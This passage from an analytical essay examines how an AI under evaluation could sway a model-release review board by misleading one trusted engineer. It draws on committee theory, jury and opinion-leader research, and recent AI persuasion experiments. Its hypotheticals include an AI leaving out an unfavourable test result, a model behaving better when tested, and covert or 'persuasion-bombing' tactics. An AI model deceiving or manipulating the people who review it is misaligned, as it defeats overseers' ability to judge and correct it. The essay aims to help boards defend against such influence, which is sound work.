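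Caillaud and Tirole prove a more general version, in which a randomly chosen pair can approve more often than a randomly chosen individual. If half the candidates resemble the chair and half resemble the second person, an individual approves 7.5% of the time and a pair 11.25%, as long as their interests are close enough for one member's approval to persuade the other. With independent interests the effect disappears, because a colleague's approval would not change the chair's mind. Whether an extra signature protects a board therefore depends on how similar the signatories' interests are.

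The most worrying result for a board is that a sponsor can raise the chance of approval by sometimes letting nobody read the file. In an example with two members, each has a 0.4 chance of gaining, which rises to 0.8 if the other gains. If one reads the file and the other follows, the chance of approval is 0.4. Now suppose the sponsor sometimes gives the file to one member, sometimes to the other and sometimes to neither, without telling them which it has done. A member who doesn't receive the file will still approve if the other is likely enough to have read it. The sponsor's best mixture raises the chance of approval to 0.625, which includes a 0.375 chance that both members approve when neither has read the file.

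The scheme requires the sponsor to stick to odds that the members know, which few real sponsors could do. It also fails if the members ask each other before the vote whether anyone has read the file. This question is simple to add to an agenda, but busy committees can easily forget to ask it.

### If reading the file doesn't reveal the truth

Throughout the model, a member who reads the file learns for certain whether she gains or loses. The sponsor can choose who reads it but cannot mislead the reader. An AI that selects what the engineer sees and leaves out the twelfth test breaks this assumption.

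In this example, the engineer would benefit from 40 of 100 releases (a probability of 0.4) and the chair from 30 (0.3), and every release that benefits her also benefits him. If his reading is reliable, he approves 40 releases, and the chair gains from 30 and loses from 10. If the AI misleads him into approving a third of the 60 releases he should refuse, he approves 60 in total, and she gains from 30 and loses from 30. If it misleads him on two thirds of them, he approves 80, and she gains from 30 and loses from 50.

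A chair who knew that the AI could mislead a colleague more than a third of the time would stop following him, since his approval would no longer raise her chance to 0.5. The cascade is harmful when she overestimates how hard he is to fool. The model assumes she cannot make this mistake, so it probably underestimates what a deceptive sponsor could achieve. The finding that members of similar groups don't gain by cutting off the sponsor's contact with a colleague rests on the same assumption.

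Evidence on whether group members catch one another's errors is mixed. One of the 2019 experiments used a small budgeting problem with a single right answer. Before discussion, 34.6% of the 104 students had the wrong answer. Of the 30 groups, 27 reached agreement, all on the right answer. But a UC Santa Barbara account of related research by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo describes a substantial risk that groups adopt false positions, even on questions where one person could show the others how to find the truth. Judging whether an AI system's odd test results are harmless is much harder than solving a budgeting problem, and a member who is right may have no short way to demonstrate it.

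Caillaud and Tirole briefly consider what might change if members could misread the file. A member who wasn't sure what he had found might pass the file to a colleague to check. In the example where the AI misleads the engineer a third of the time, suppose the chair also reads the file, and the AI misleads her equally often but independently of him. The releases that harm her then fall from 30 to 10. But if both rely on the same AI to explain the file, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and she will catch fewer of his.

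## What happens when an influential person joins a small group

The two averaging rules give different predictions of how far one member can move the rest, so a board needs evidence from real groups. Boudreau and colleagues provide some of the best, because they randomly assigned union leaders to discussion groups of garment workers in Myanmar and compared how members' private views changed.

In early 2020, Myanmar's minimum wage was 4,800 kyat a day (about $3.54) and due for revision that May. The country's largest union confederation wanted to know what workers thought before it negotiated the new wage, so it invited people from unionised factories to discussion sessions. The researchers divided about 900 workers from 17 factories into 202 groups of five or six. Some groups included a line leader (an unelected union organiser) from the workers' own factory, some included one from a different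 factory, and the rest had none. Nobody introduced the leaders or told them what to do. Each group spent half an hour discussing the minimum wage its members wanted and the one they expected, with no instruction to agree. The researchers asked every worker for both figures before and after the discussion.

Workers in groups without a leader finished an average of 1,194 kyat away from the wage that union leaders preferred. With a leader in the group, that distance was 266 kyat (about 20 US cents a day) smaller, a drop of 22%. If leaders had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear only about 2% of the time (p = 0.023). The 22% is the effect of having a leader in the group instead of an ordinary worker, so a board can't use it as an influence weight.

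Leaders from the workers' own factory reduced the distance by about 25%, and leaders from other factories reduced it by about 18%. The second figure could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the researchers also couldn't distinguish the two effects. It is therefore plausible that someone with few ties to a group can influence it in half an hour.

On average, line leaders wanted a wage only 28 kyat higher than workers did, but workers' views varied much more. The standard deviation of workers' preferred wages was 79% of the average, compared with 19% for leaders. The leaders did not clearly draw workers towards the middle of their own group, as a neutral chair might, but much of the effect was probably people with unusual views moving towards a figure that many of their colleagues already found reasonable. A persuaded engineer has a harder job getting a doubtful panel to approve a release.

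### How the leaders did it

Leaders seldom mentioned their role in the union. The researchers had transcripts of 167 discussions, 105 of them with a union leader present, and someone identified themselves as a union leader in only five of those. In 97 of the other 100, the transcribers noticed a person who led the discussion or explained the questions. They also noticed such a person in 24 of the 62 groups without a union leader. The researchers didn't test this difference, because the transcribers may have known which groups had leaders.

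Leaders were also more likely than other members to be the first to mention the preferred wage that their group later wrote down. They made up about 20% of their groups' members, but a leader mentioned it first in 36.5% of the groups that the researchers could check.

Ordinary workers spoke about a third fewer words when a leader was present, but observers rated those groups as more active, with fewer distracted members. The workers also reported being more engaged and were much more likely to feel that the group had reached agreement. A board therefore can't treat a lively, friendly meeting as a sign that its members examined the case for themselves.

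Most of the drop in workers' speech came from groups with a leader from their own factory, where workers spoke about 41% fewer words. In groups with a leader from elsewhere, the drop was about 16%, which could be due to chance. If those outside leaders did move opinion almost as much, they did so without taking over the conversation, and a count of speaking time would have missed some of their influence.

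In a second experiment that day, the researchers asked workers to give up the rest of their only day off to answer another survey. An invitation from a leader worked no better than one from the research staff. But attendance was 12 percentage points higher when workers heard that a leader was inviting nearly everyone in their group than when they heard that the leader was inviting only one person. The researchers had promised a donation to a training centre for each group that attended in full, so workers had a reason to care what the others would do. The difference is consistent with leaders affecting what people do by changing what they expect one another to do, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.15) because the pandemic had cut the sample.

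### Why preferences moved and forecasts did not

Leaders had almost no effect on the wage that workers expected. Without a leader, workers' forecasts ended up 654 kyat away from those of union leaders, and a leader's presence reduced that gap by 12 kyat, or 2%. Yet leaders were the first to mention the group's forecast in 38.6% of the groups checked, about as often as they were first to mention the preferred wage. Speaking first and steering the discussion were evidently not enough to bring workers' forecasts much closer to those of union leaders.

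Boudreau and colleagues suggest two reasons. Workers' forecasts were already close together, with a standard deviation of only 16% of the average, so leaders had less disagreement to remove. Line leaders also probably knew little more than anyone else about how the negotiations would end, because they spent little time with factory managers or with leaders of other unions.

To make a release decision, the panel has to estimate the chance of a serious fault and then decide how much risk is acceptable. The Myanmar result doesn't support the conclusion that an influential member can affect only the second step. The panel relies on the engineer precisely because he knows more than his colleagues about the fault, whereas the line leaders had no such advantage on the negotiations. If his colleagues' estimates are also far apart, he has more room to move them than the leaders had.

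The pattern could also have arisen because workers wanted to please a union leader, and so adjusted the wage they said they wanted but not their forecasts. That would make the experiment less worrying. The researchers tried to prevent this by not announcing the leaders, and they allowed only research staff and participants on site to limit any influence from the union confederation (Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues, 2024, *Supplementary Materials*). But workers in groups with a leader were more likely to sense that one was there, and they knew that the confederation would receive a summary of their discussion. Some of the 22% may therefore reflect politeness. Union members were also over-represented, at 67% of participants compared with 47% of sewing workers in the factories with full records, but the main result held when the data were reweighted to correct for this.

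### From a garment factory to a review board

The experiment tests only the last step of the indirect route. The line leaders were arguing for a position their union already held, not one that an outsider had just persuaded them to take. Most workers also had good reason to think the union was on their side on that subject. The engineer, by contrast, would be arguing for a conclusion that he had opposed a few weeks earlier and that suits the company under review.

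Nobody can look up the correct minimum wage, either, but members of a review board have weeks to open the test logs, ask for another trial or call in a second specialist. This is an advantage only for members who can understand what they find, which the economist and the administrator could not.

Two other field studies, both of public consultations, reached different results on how much one person matters. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2011), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe that randomly assigned discussion leaders to meetings. The leader's identity often accounted for more than a third of the variation in the meetings' conclusions. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues held a nationwide deliberation in Tanzania about what to do with newly discovered natural gas. Opinions changed, for example towards more support for independent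 oversight of the revenues, but the researchers found no evidence that facilitators or fellow participants caused the changes.

The Tanzanian participants also heard from nationally recognised experts, so they didn't depend on whoever was running their small group. That may explain why the two studies had different results, although they also differed in country, questions and methods. If it does, a board would be safer with several independent sources of technical advice.

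### What juries add

Juries are closer to review boards in that they have to reach a decision and often have to reach it together. According to *Jury Research in America*, an early review, most jurors don't change their opinions in the jury room, and the side with a majority on the first ballot eventually wins in about 90% of cases. The best-known source for that figure is *The American Jury* (1966) by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who reconstructed first ballots by interviewing jurors after 225 trials. They concluded that deliberation usually made little difference.

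On that evidence, an influential juror would rarely matter after the first vote, but the 90% doesn't show why the majority wins. Jurors have all sat through the same trial, and *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials* describes the strength of the trial evidence as the main factor in verdicts. The holdouts may give way because their case is weak, which is the reflection problem again. A first ballot also misses any earlier influence, such as the engineer's report to the panel on his trials.

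Juries sometimes decide against a large initial majority. *The Hung Jury* (Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2003) examined 89 trials in which a strong majority of jurors first favoured conviction, and the jury acquitted in 11 of them, or 12%. In 71 trials with a strong first majority for acquittal, the jury convicted in three, or 4%. With only 14 reversals in total, the difference could be due to chance. But it is what one would expect if requiring proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt helps jurors who argue for caution. Requiring developers to prove a model safe might similarly help doubters on a review board, and make it harder for a member persuaded by an AI to win the board's approval.

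Jurors may also vote for a verdict they don't believe in. Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, used data from nearly 3,500 jurors in serious criminal cases who had said how they would have decided alone. More than a third would have decided differently from their jury, yet only about 6% of criminal juries fail to reach a verdict. Many jurors must therefore have gone along with the others.

The averaging models describe carry-over in members' beliefs, which may move only a little under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. But a release needs members' votes, and the lawyer might vote with the engineer while privately keeping most of her doubts. A board that measured only changes in belief could underestimate the engineer's effect on its decisions.

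These tallies can't show whether a foreperson or a juror with a prestigious job swayed the others, because they record votes, not who persuaded whom. Researchers haven't even settled the simpler question of who participates most. *Jury Research in America* notes conflicting reports on whether men or women participate more in mock juries.

### Does influence go to the member who is right?

Groups can follow their most accurate members when they find out who was right, and a misled engineer would then lose influence as soon as he started making mistakes. *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks* studied teams working through a series of problems with correct answers, and linked members' influence to their expertise and confidence. Teammates on such problems can notice who keeps getting them right.

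Review boards seldom get that kind of feedback. If the panel approves a model and nothing bad happens, its members still don't know whether the engineer judged the risk correctly or was lucky. If the panel refuses, they may never learn whether the engineer was right. Confidence and reputation probably influence the group more under those conditions, and a person can keep both after a serious error.

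The Myanmar line leaders scored about the same as other workers on a reasoning test and had about as many years of schooling, so greater ability of the kind that tests measure doesn't explain their influence. They were more outgoing, more conscientious and less anxious, and they had about two years' more experience in garment work. Boudreau and colleagues also compared line leaders who closely resembled elected union presidents, in personality, ability and background, with those who did not. Those who resembled the presidents brought workers 26% closer to the union's preferred wage, compared with 19% for the others. The researchers take this as a sign that charisma matters, but a gap of that size would appear about half the time by chance.

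Personality can't be the whole explanation. The researchers picked out the worker in each leaderless group who most resembled a line leader, and checked whether opinion moved towards that person. It moved less than it did towards the real leaders, who presumably offered something else, perhaps a clear position and reasons for it.

People also judge informants who agree with one another to be more accurate and more competent, according to six experiments with 1,197 participants in the UK (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025). The paper's simulations show that this inference is often sensible when the informants' estimates are independent and unbiased. The panel members' estimates wouldn't meet those conditions, so colleagues who merely followed the engineer could make him look more competent.

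Agreement strongly influences people, even among strangers. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 real claims after reading mock social-media posts about them. When the posts agreed, almost all participants moved their beliefs toward the posts' view. Unlike those participants, board members can ask a colleague whether she reached her view herself or took it from someone else.

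### Do human persuaders already use this route?

Companies and campaigners tried to influence committees long before AI, but the available evidence suggests that people are often poor at choosing whom to persuade. A board that has coped with their attempts therefore might not cope with an AI that is better at finding its most trusted member.

Rucker, who studies persuasion at Northwestern University, and colleagues ran eight experiments on whether people prefer broad or strong support. Participants might choose between a message that left 90% of an audience slightly in favour and one that left 60% strongly in favour. Most chose the message with more supporters, even when both would succeed. They used the number of supporters as a shortcut for judging the options, gave little thought to how firm the support was, and liked the idea of a harmonious group.

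In some experiments, participants played against an invented opponent who could win over their weakest supporters. Most still chose a lukewarm majority, even though it could lose them the game and a few firm supporters would have won it. In one study, participants shifted towards the better strategy when the researchers told them there was a right answer, offered a bonus for winning and encouraged them to think through the opponent's moves.

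A persuader with this habit would tend to spread effort across all the board members. As Rucker points out, that may work well in a quick yes-or-no vote. If the members will argue for a month first, mild approval from four of them may not last once the engineer objects, and his firm support would be worth more.

However, the experiments don't directly test the indirect route. Participants chose between many weak supporters and fewer strong ones, and nobody told them that some members of the audience could influence the others. People might choose better if they knew that. Professional lobbyists may also do better than students and other volunteers.

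So a board shouldn't assume that its past visitors tested this weakness thoroughly. Some may have concentrated on the chair, or tried to please everyone, because they never worked out whom the others followed. Rucker and colleagues studied only people, and an AI might also prefer the larger number of supporters. But a bonus and some encouragement to think ahead reduced the error, which suggests that it isn't very hard to correct.

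## What trials of opinion leaders in large networks show

Research on opinion leaders began with voters and shoppers. A 1944 study by Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet found that Americans choosing a presidential candidate learned about the candidates mainly from friends, neighbours and relatives. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld followed it in 1955 with *Personal Influence*, based mostly on a study of 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. In their *two-step flow* model, the mass media reach a small number of attentive people, the opinion leaders, who then influence everyone else. Centola (2020), in *Influencers, Backfire Effects and the Power of the Periphery*, writes that the media directly reached perhaps 5% of people.

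The indirect route has the same two steps, with an AI in place of the media and the engineer as the opinion leader. Like a trusted member, Katz and Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders held no particular office, influenced people they knew personally, and drew part of their influence from a reputation for expertise on certain topics.

Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, cite a count of more than 3,900 studies of opinion leaders and personal influence in the decades after the Decatur study. They accept that some people influence those around them more than others do, but doubt that this is enough to make such people important to what a whole population ends up thinking.

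### A simulation of 10,000 people

Watts and Dodds simulated a population of 10,000 people who all start with option A and can switch to option B. Each person influences a few randomly chosen others, and switches to B once a large enough share of the people who influence them have switched. In the main example this threshold is 18%, so someone who listens to five people switches as soon as one of them does (20%), while someone who listens to six needs two of them to switch first, because one in six is only 17%.

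Each run starts with one person switching to B. That person may lead some of the people they influence to switch, who may then influence others, and the run ends when nobody else switches. Watts and Dodds used the term "influentials" for the 10% of people who influenced the most others. Over many runs, they compared how far B spread when an influential switched first with how far it spread when an average person did.

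The result depended mostly on how many connections people had. If they had too few, the change soon stopped spreading because it could not reach enough new people. If they had too many, one converted contact was too small a share of their contacts to change their minds. Between these extremes, almost anybody could start a cascade that spread through much of the population. When people had three connections on average, an influential directly influenced about six others, twice the average, but started cascades barely larger than an average person's.

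The large cascades depended on a critical mass of people who would switch after just one of their contacts had switched. If enough of these people were linked to one another, the change spread among them first and then to the rest of the population. They were seldom influentials, because in this model anyone who influences many people also listens to many, so a single convert rarely changes their mind. Watts and Dodds compare a cascade to a forest fire, whose size depends on the wind and the dry wood and hardly at all on the spark.

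In some versions of the model, influentials started disproportionately large cascades when conditions barely allowed a large cascade. They mattered more when influence was very unequal, with the most influential person directly influencing 119 people instead of 12. At one edge of the range where large cascades could happen, the top 10% in this unequal network started cascades more than ten times the average size, although they directly influenced only about six times as many people as average. But Watts and Dodds knew of no study in which one person had directly influenced more than 100 others.

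They also tried a rule that works like an infection, in which every meeting with a convert carries the same chance of conversion. Under this rule, when connections were sparse, extremely influential people were important as early converts but not as the people who started the cascade. Dividing the population into groups generally made influentials less important. In close-knit groups, influentials sometimes started smaller cascades than average people did, because they mixed with other influentials, who were hard to convert.

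Watts and Dodds say that their simulations can't settle whether influentials matter in real life. For a board, the important assumption in the simulations is that influentials reach more people than others do, but each listener gives their views no more weight than anyone else's. The engineer reaches four people, like every other member of the panel, but they give his view much more weight.

### When well-connected people block a change

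Centola argues that people with many contacts can hold a new idea back. He compares a senior manager at a very large company, who has hundreds of professional contacts, with a manager at a start-up who has a few dozen. The senior manager will probably hear of a new management method first, when hardly any of her contacts use it. Ten adopters would be 2% of her contacts if she had 500, but 25% of the start-up manager's if he had 40. More people also watch the senior manager, so a bad decision would do more harm to her reputation. She may wait until the method is standard practice, when nobody could blame her personally for adopting it.

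The argument applies to ideas that people accept only after several others have, which Centola calls *complex contagions*. People accept news and gossip after hearing them once, so these are *simple contagions*, which well-connected people spread very efficiently. Centola cites a study of Chinese social media in which political and moral messages travelled up to five times further from clusters of ordinary users than from accounts with more than 100,000 connections.

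This is somewhat reassuring for a board. A well-known engineer might hesitate to approve a model that behaves better when it is being tested, because colleagues in his field would be surprised. But they can only have this effect if they know about the case, and a board's papers are often confidential. Centola also makes an exception for ideas that fit what a group already believes, which spread easily from its most central people. If the panel would privately prefer to approve the release, the engineer's change of mind will meet little resistance.

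### Trials that chose where to start

Trials have had mixed results on whether campaigns do better when they start with well-connected people rather than people chosen at random. In 2015 Kim and colleagues reported a trial that promoted multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water in 32 Honduran villages. In some villages they started with the 5% of people whom others most often named as friends or close relatives, and in others they started with random villagers. Starting with the most-named people was not reliably better.

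Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, reanalysed the trial to find out why. Among the nine villages where the chlorine campaign began with the most-named people, take-up was lower where social ties were more concentrated on a few villagers. For multivitamins, the relationship was flat or slightly reversed, mainly because of one village. Hsiao and Christakis think people needed more encouragement from one another to use chlorine than to take multivitamins. However, they infer this from chlorine's lower take-up, which could have other causes, and nine villages is a small sample.

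Their simulations suggest a reason for the chlorine result. In a network of 100 people, the ten best-connected adopted first, and others adopted once 15% of their contacts had. Everyone adopted when ties were random, but only slightly more than half did when ties were concentrated on a few people. People whose main tie is to a popular person have few ties to that person's other followers, so they can't encourage one another.

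A panel lacks this obstacle because its members all talk to each other. Once the economist and the administrator have adopted the engineer's view, the lawyer hears it from three colleagues. An idea that needs repeated encouragement could spread more easily on a panel than in a village.

*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Health workers visited some households for 22 months to teach them about the health of mothers and babies. In one set of villages, the researchers chose these households at random. In another, they picked random households and then taught a friend of each instead. People with more connections are named as friends more often, so this method tends to find them without mapping the network first.

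The researchers then measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and behaviour among all the villagers, visited or not. Starting with friends was clearly more efficient on 34 of the measures, reducing the share of households that needed teaching by an average of 7.4% on those measures. Knowledge spread more easily than behaviour. *Algorithms for seeding social networks*, a trial with 2,491 women in 50 residential buildings in Mumbai, also found that starting with friends, or with pairs of friends, increased adoption in a campaign for iron-fortified salt.

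A person's position in a network can help an idea spread, but the advantage in Honduras was modest and appeared on fewer than a third of the measures. Like the raffle trials in Karnataka, these trials are weak evidence about whose judgment people adopt.

### Doctors and the colleagues they follow

A review board is more like a hospital department than a village, because its members are professionals who can read the evidence themselves. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reviews 24 randomised trials in which respected health workers, mostly doctors, encouraged their colleagues to follow good evidence. In most of the trials, researchers found these leaders by asking staff which colleagues were knowledgeable and influential. The review, published by the medical research network Cochrane, distinguishes them from "champions" whom managers appoint, since a champion's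 influence may come from rank.

In the 18 trials whose figures the reviewers could combine, the median improvement in following recommended practice was 10.8 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between 3.5 and 14.6. In a hospital where 50% of patients were getting the recommended treatment, the median improvement would raise the share to about 61%. The reviewers have moderate confidence in the result because many of the trials had a risk of bias.

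Most trials combined the leaders with something else, such as lectures or reminders. In five of them, both groups received the same extra help but only one had opinion leaders. The median improvement was 7.1 points, and the middle half of results ranged from a decline of 1.4 points to a gain of 19. This is probably a better estimate of what the leaders added, and in some places they may have added nothing.

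In three trials, the leaders only signed a summary of the evidence, which the researchers faxed to a patient's doctor. Two of these trials found no effect and one found an improvement. Three trials are too few to be sure, but a respected person's signature on a document may have less influence than a conversation with that person. If so, a board should pay more attention to what the engineer tells his colleagues than to his signature on a report.

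A board can't learn from the review how much more influential a trusted member is than an ordinary one, because the trials compared having leaders with not having them. An ordinary colleague who made the same effort might have done as well. The leaders also recommended treatments backed by good evidence, which their colleagues could look up. A misled engineer would be recommending something false, which ought to make his colleagues harder to persuade, but they would also find his claim harder to check.

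### When a company pays the expert

Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, studied a case closer to the indirect route, because a company with a stake in the outcome chose the experts. Between 2014 and 2016, drug companies gave US doctors $103 million in payments and gifts connected with three new blood thinners. Many doctors received a free lunch. Fewer than 1% received speaking or consulting fees, usually more than $2,000 at a time, and most of these doctors were heart specialists with many professional contacts.

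Agha and Zeltzer treated two doctors as colleagues if they had at least 11 Medicare patients in common in 2013. They then measured how prescriptions changed after one of the two received a fee, allowing for any payments to the other. In their sample, each quarter with a fee raised the paid doctor's own prescribing of the drug by 0.37 patients a quarter, or 6%, and each colleague's by 0.02 patients, or about 2%. A paid doctor had about 62 colleagues, so together they added about 1.24 patients, more than three times the paid doctor's own increase. Over three years, payments and gifts of all kinds raised prescriptions for these drugs by 23%, and one-fourth of that rise came through colleagues.

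The companies did not choose doctors at random, and prescribing was already rising among the paid doctors and their colleagues before the first payment. Agha and Zeltzer adjusted for these earlier trends. They also compared paid doctors and their colleagues with similar doctors in the same regions and found a slightly larger effect on colleagues. Some other difference could still explain part of the result, but their evidence is fairly strong.

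Only the first doctor received the fee, so the colleagues were responding to someone they worked with, as the panel responds to the engineer. The effect was more than three times as large between doctors who shared many patients as between those who shared few. Fees paid to a colleague's colleagues seemed to affect a doctor's prescribing too, even when the doctor had no direct tie to them. Agha and Zeltzer take this as a sign that doctors learn partly by seeing what others prescribe. Board members might likewise follow the engineer's vote without hearing him argue for it.

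Medical training did not noticeably reduce this influence. Agha and Zeltzer found no evidence that the payments brought prescribing closer to clinical guidelines among either the paid doctors or their colleagues. According to an article on VoxEU, a hospital that limits payments to its own doctors is only partly protected, because those doctors also work with paid doctors elsewhere. Similarly, the person a board's engineer trusts most may not be on the board.

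In this study, each colleague's increase in prescribing was about 5% of the paid doctor's. But the colleagues had been prescribing the drugs to far fewer patients, an average of 1.12 a quarter compared with 5.94 for the paid doctors. As a proportion of what each normally prescribed, the colleague's increase was nearly a third of the paid doctor's. The proportional comparison may be fairer for a board, where there is no such difference in patient numbers between members. Neither figure is a good forecast of carry-over on a board, because the doctors were making separate decisions about their own patients and never had to agree.

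### What applies to a panel of five to fifteen

On a panel whose members all talk to each other, everyone has the same number of contacts, so there is no best-connected 10%. With Watts and Dodds' threshold of 18%, any one member of a panel of five could get all the others to switch, because one colleague in four is 25%. On a panel of fifteen, one colleague in 14 is only 7%, so three members would have to switch before anyone followed. In both cases, it makes no difference which members switch first.

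Which member is persuaded matters when members give their colleagues unequal weight. Suppose each member of the invented panel approves when the colleagues who already approve hold at least half of the weight she gives to colleagues. In the panel's table of weights, the lawyer gives her four colleagues a total of 0.60, of which the engineer holds 0.40, or two thirds, so his approval is enough to win hers. The chair, the economist and the administrator share the remaining third, so they could not win her approval even if all three approved.

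The engineer's share is between 58% and 69% for each of his four colleagues, so under this rule he could get all of them to approve. If they each required 70%, he could not get any of them to approve alone. His power therefore depends on how much agreement his colleagues require before they approve, as well as on how much they trust him.

The large simulations don't test any of this. They follow changes through thousands of people with a few contacts each. Their main result concerns how a change gets beyond the first person's circle, but a board is small enough to be one circle. Watts and Dodds' results are therefore no reason to think a persuaded engineer is harmless. Nor does the popularity of the two-step flow suggest that he will decide the outcome. The trials among doctors and the Myanmar experiment are better evidence, and they found real but moderate effects.

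Watts and Dodds' point about easily influenced people is still useful to a board. If four members would each approve on the word of any one colleague, protecting the engineer will not help much, because an AI could persuade the economist instead. The questionnaire on whom members follow should therefore also cover how many colleagues would have to approve before a member would approve without reading the file.

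## How far an AI can move a trusted member

The earlier calculations assumed that an AI could shift the engineer's estimate by 20 points. It is hard to know whether an AI could do this, because most experiments on AI persuasion involve members of the public discussing politics. A board has to judge how much of that evidence applies to an expert reviewing a model.

### Fourteen minutes with a persuasive AI

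The best comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, collecting 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

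In the first two experiments, AI moved people's ratings an average of 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. Across the first three experiments combined, AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, had spent about eight paid hours researching them, and were competing for a top prize of £1,000. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

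This is a recent change. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven earlier studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The newest model in those studies was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several of them tested a single written message from GPT-3 rather than a conversation. The 2026 experiments ended in May, so they also leave out the newest models a board may now have to review.

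AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. This is a reason for boards to consider limiting the length of AI messages.

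The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

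The researchers didn't vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so they can't be sure that the claims themselves persuaded people. But an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 participants also suggests that they did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. On this evidence, a board should worry more about how much an AI can tell the engineer that he has no time to check than about whether it knows his personality.

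Most of the effect had worn off by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

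A single conversation in spring should therefore have little effect on a vote in autumn. But the invented engineer was still talking to the model in the weeks before the meeting, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. The panel may also approve the release before his doubts return.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

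Giving away part of a pound is a much smaller step than approving a model. The participants also had little reason to be on their guard, because they were survey volunteers talking to strangers and nobody was relying on them to get the answer right. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). These figures compare AI with humans, so they don't measure how much less the AI itself moved well-informed people. A volunteer who follows the news also knows far less about British policy than the engineer knows about software faults.

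### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

An AI might try to avoid suspicion by persuading people covertly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters who had been using it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. A third group used only the ordinary chatbot.

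Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue, mentioning basic income in only 3.4% of conversations and never to 40% of its users. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity can't fully explain the gap between the two chatbots' effects, because users whose habits gave the covert chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a user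 might have seen the covert arguments weeks earlier.

This is less reassuring for a review board than it looks, because the panel sends the engineer to question the model about its own test results. The conversation therefore starts on that subject, and the engineer will expect long answers.

A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to his situation. While participants were still getting used to the chatbot, Velez and colleagues paid them to discuss social media with it. The chatbot had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the covert arguments on basic income and nearly half that of the open conversation, although people may hold their views on one subject more strongly than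 on the other.

Users with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than other users to call it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as other users trusted theirs, and sent it about as many messages. The open conversation was much more obviously an attempt to persuade, and it still changed people's minds.

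Recognising persuasion is therefore not enough to resist it, though suspicion of the source may help. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), GPT-4.1 argued over three rounds for the consensus view among economists, and it was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. An engineer who sees the model as an advocate for the company that built it might similarly discount what it tells him.

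### Professionals who argued back

The people in these experiments could end a conversation whenever they lost interest, but the engineer's job is to press the model until he gets a satisfactory answer. Researchers studied what happened when professional staff at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did this. The staff used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment, and 72 of them tried to check its answers. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified GPT-4's replies.

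Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports that GPT-4 tended to defend its original recommendation more intensely the harder the consultants pushed. At first it produced more supporting statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them it was being open, but didn't change its conclusion. After further challenges it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and attempts to build rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it gave users large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't requested, which could overwhelm them into overriding their own judgment.

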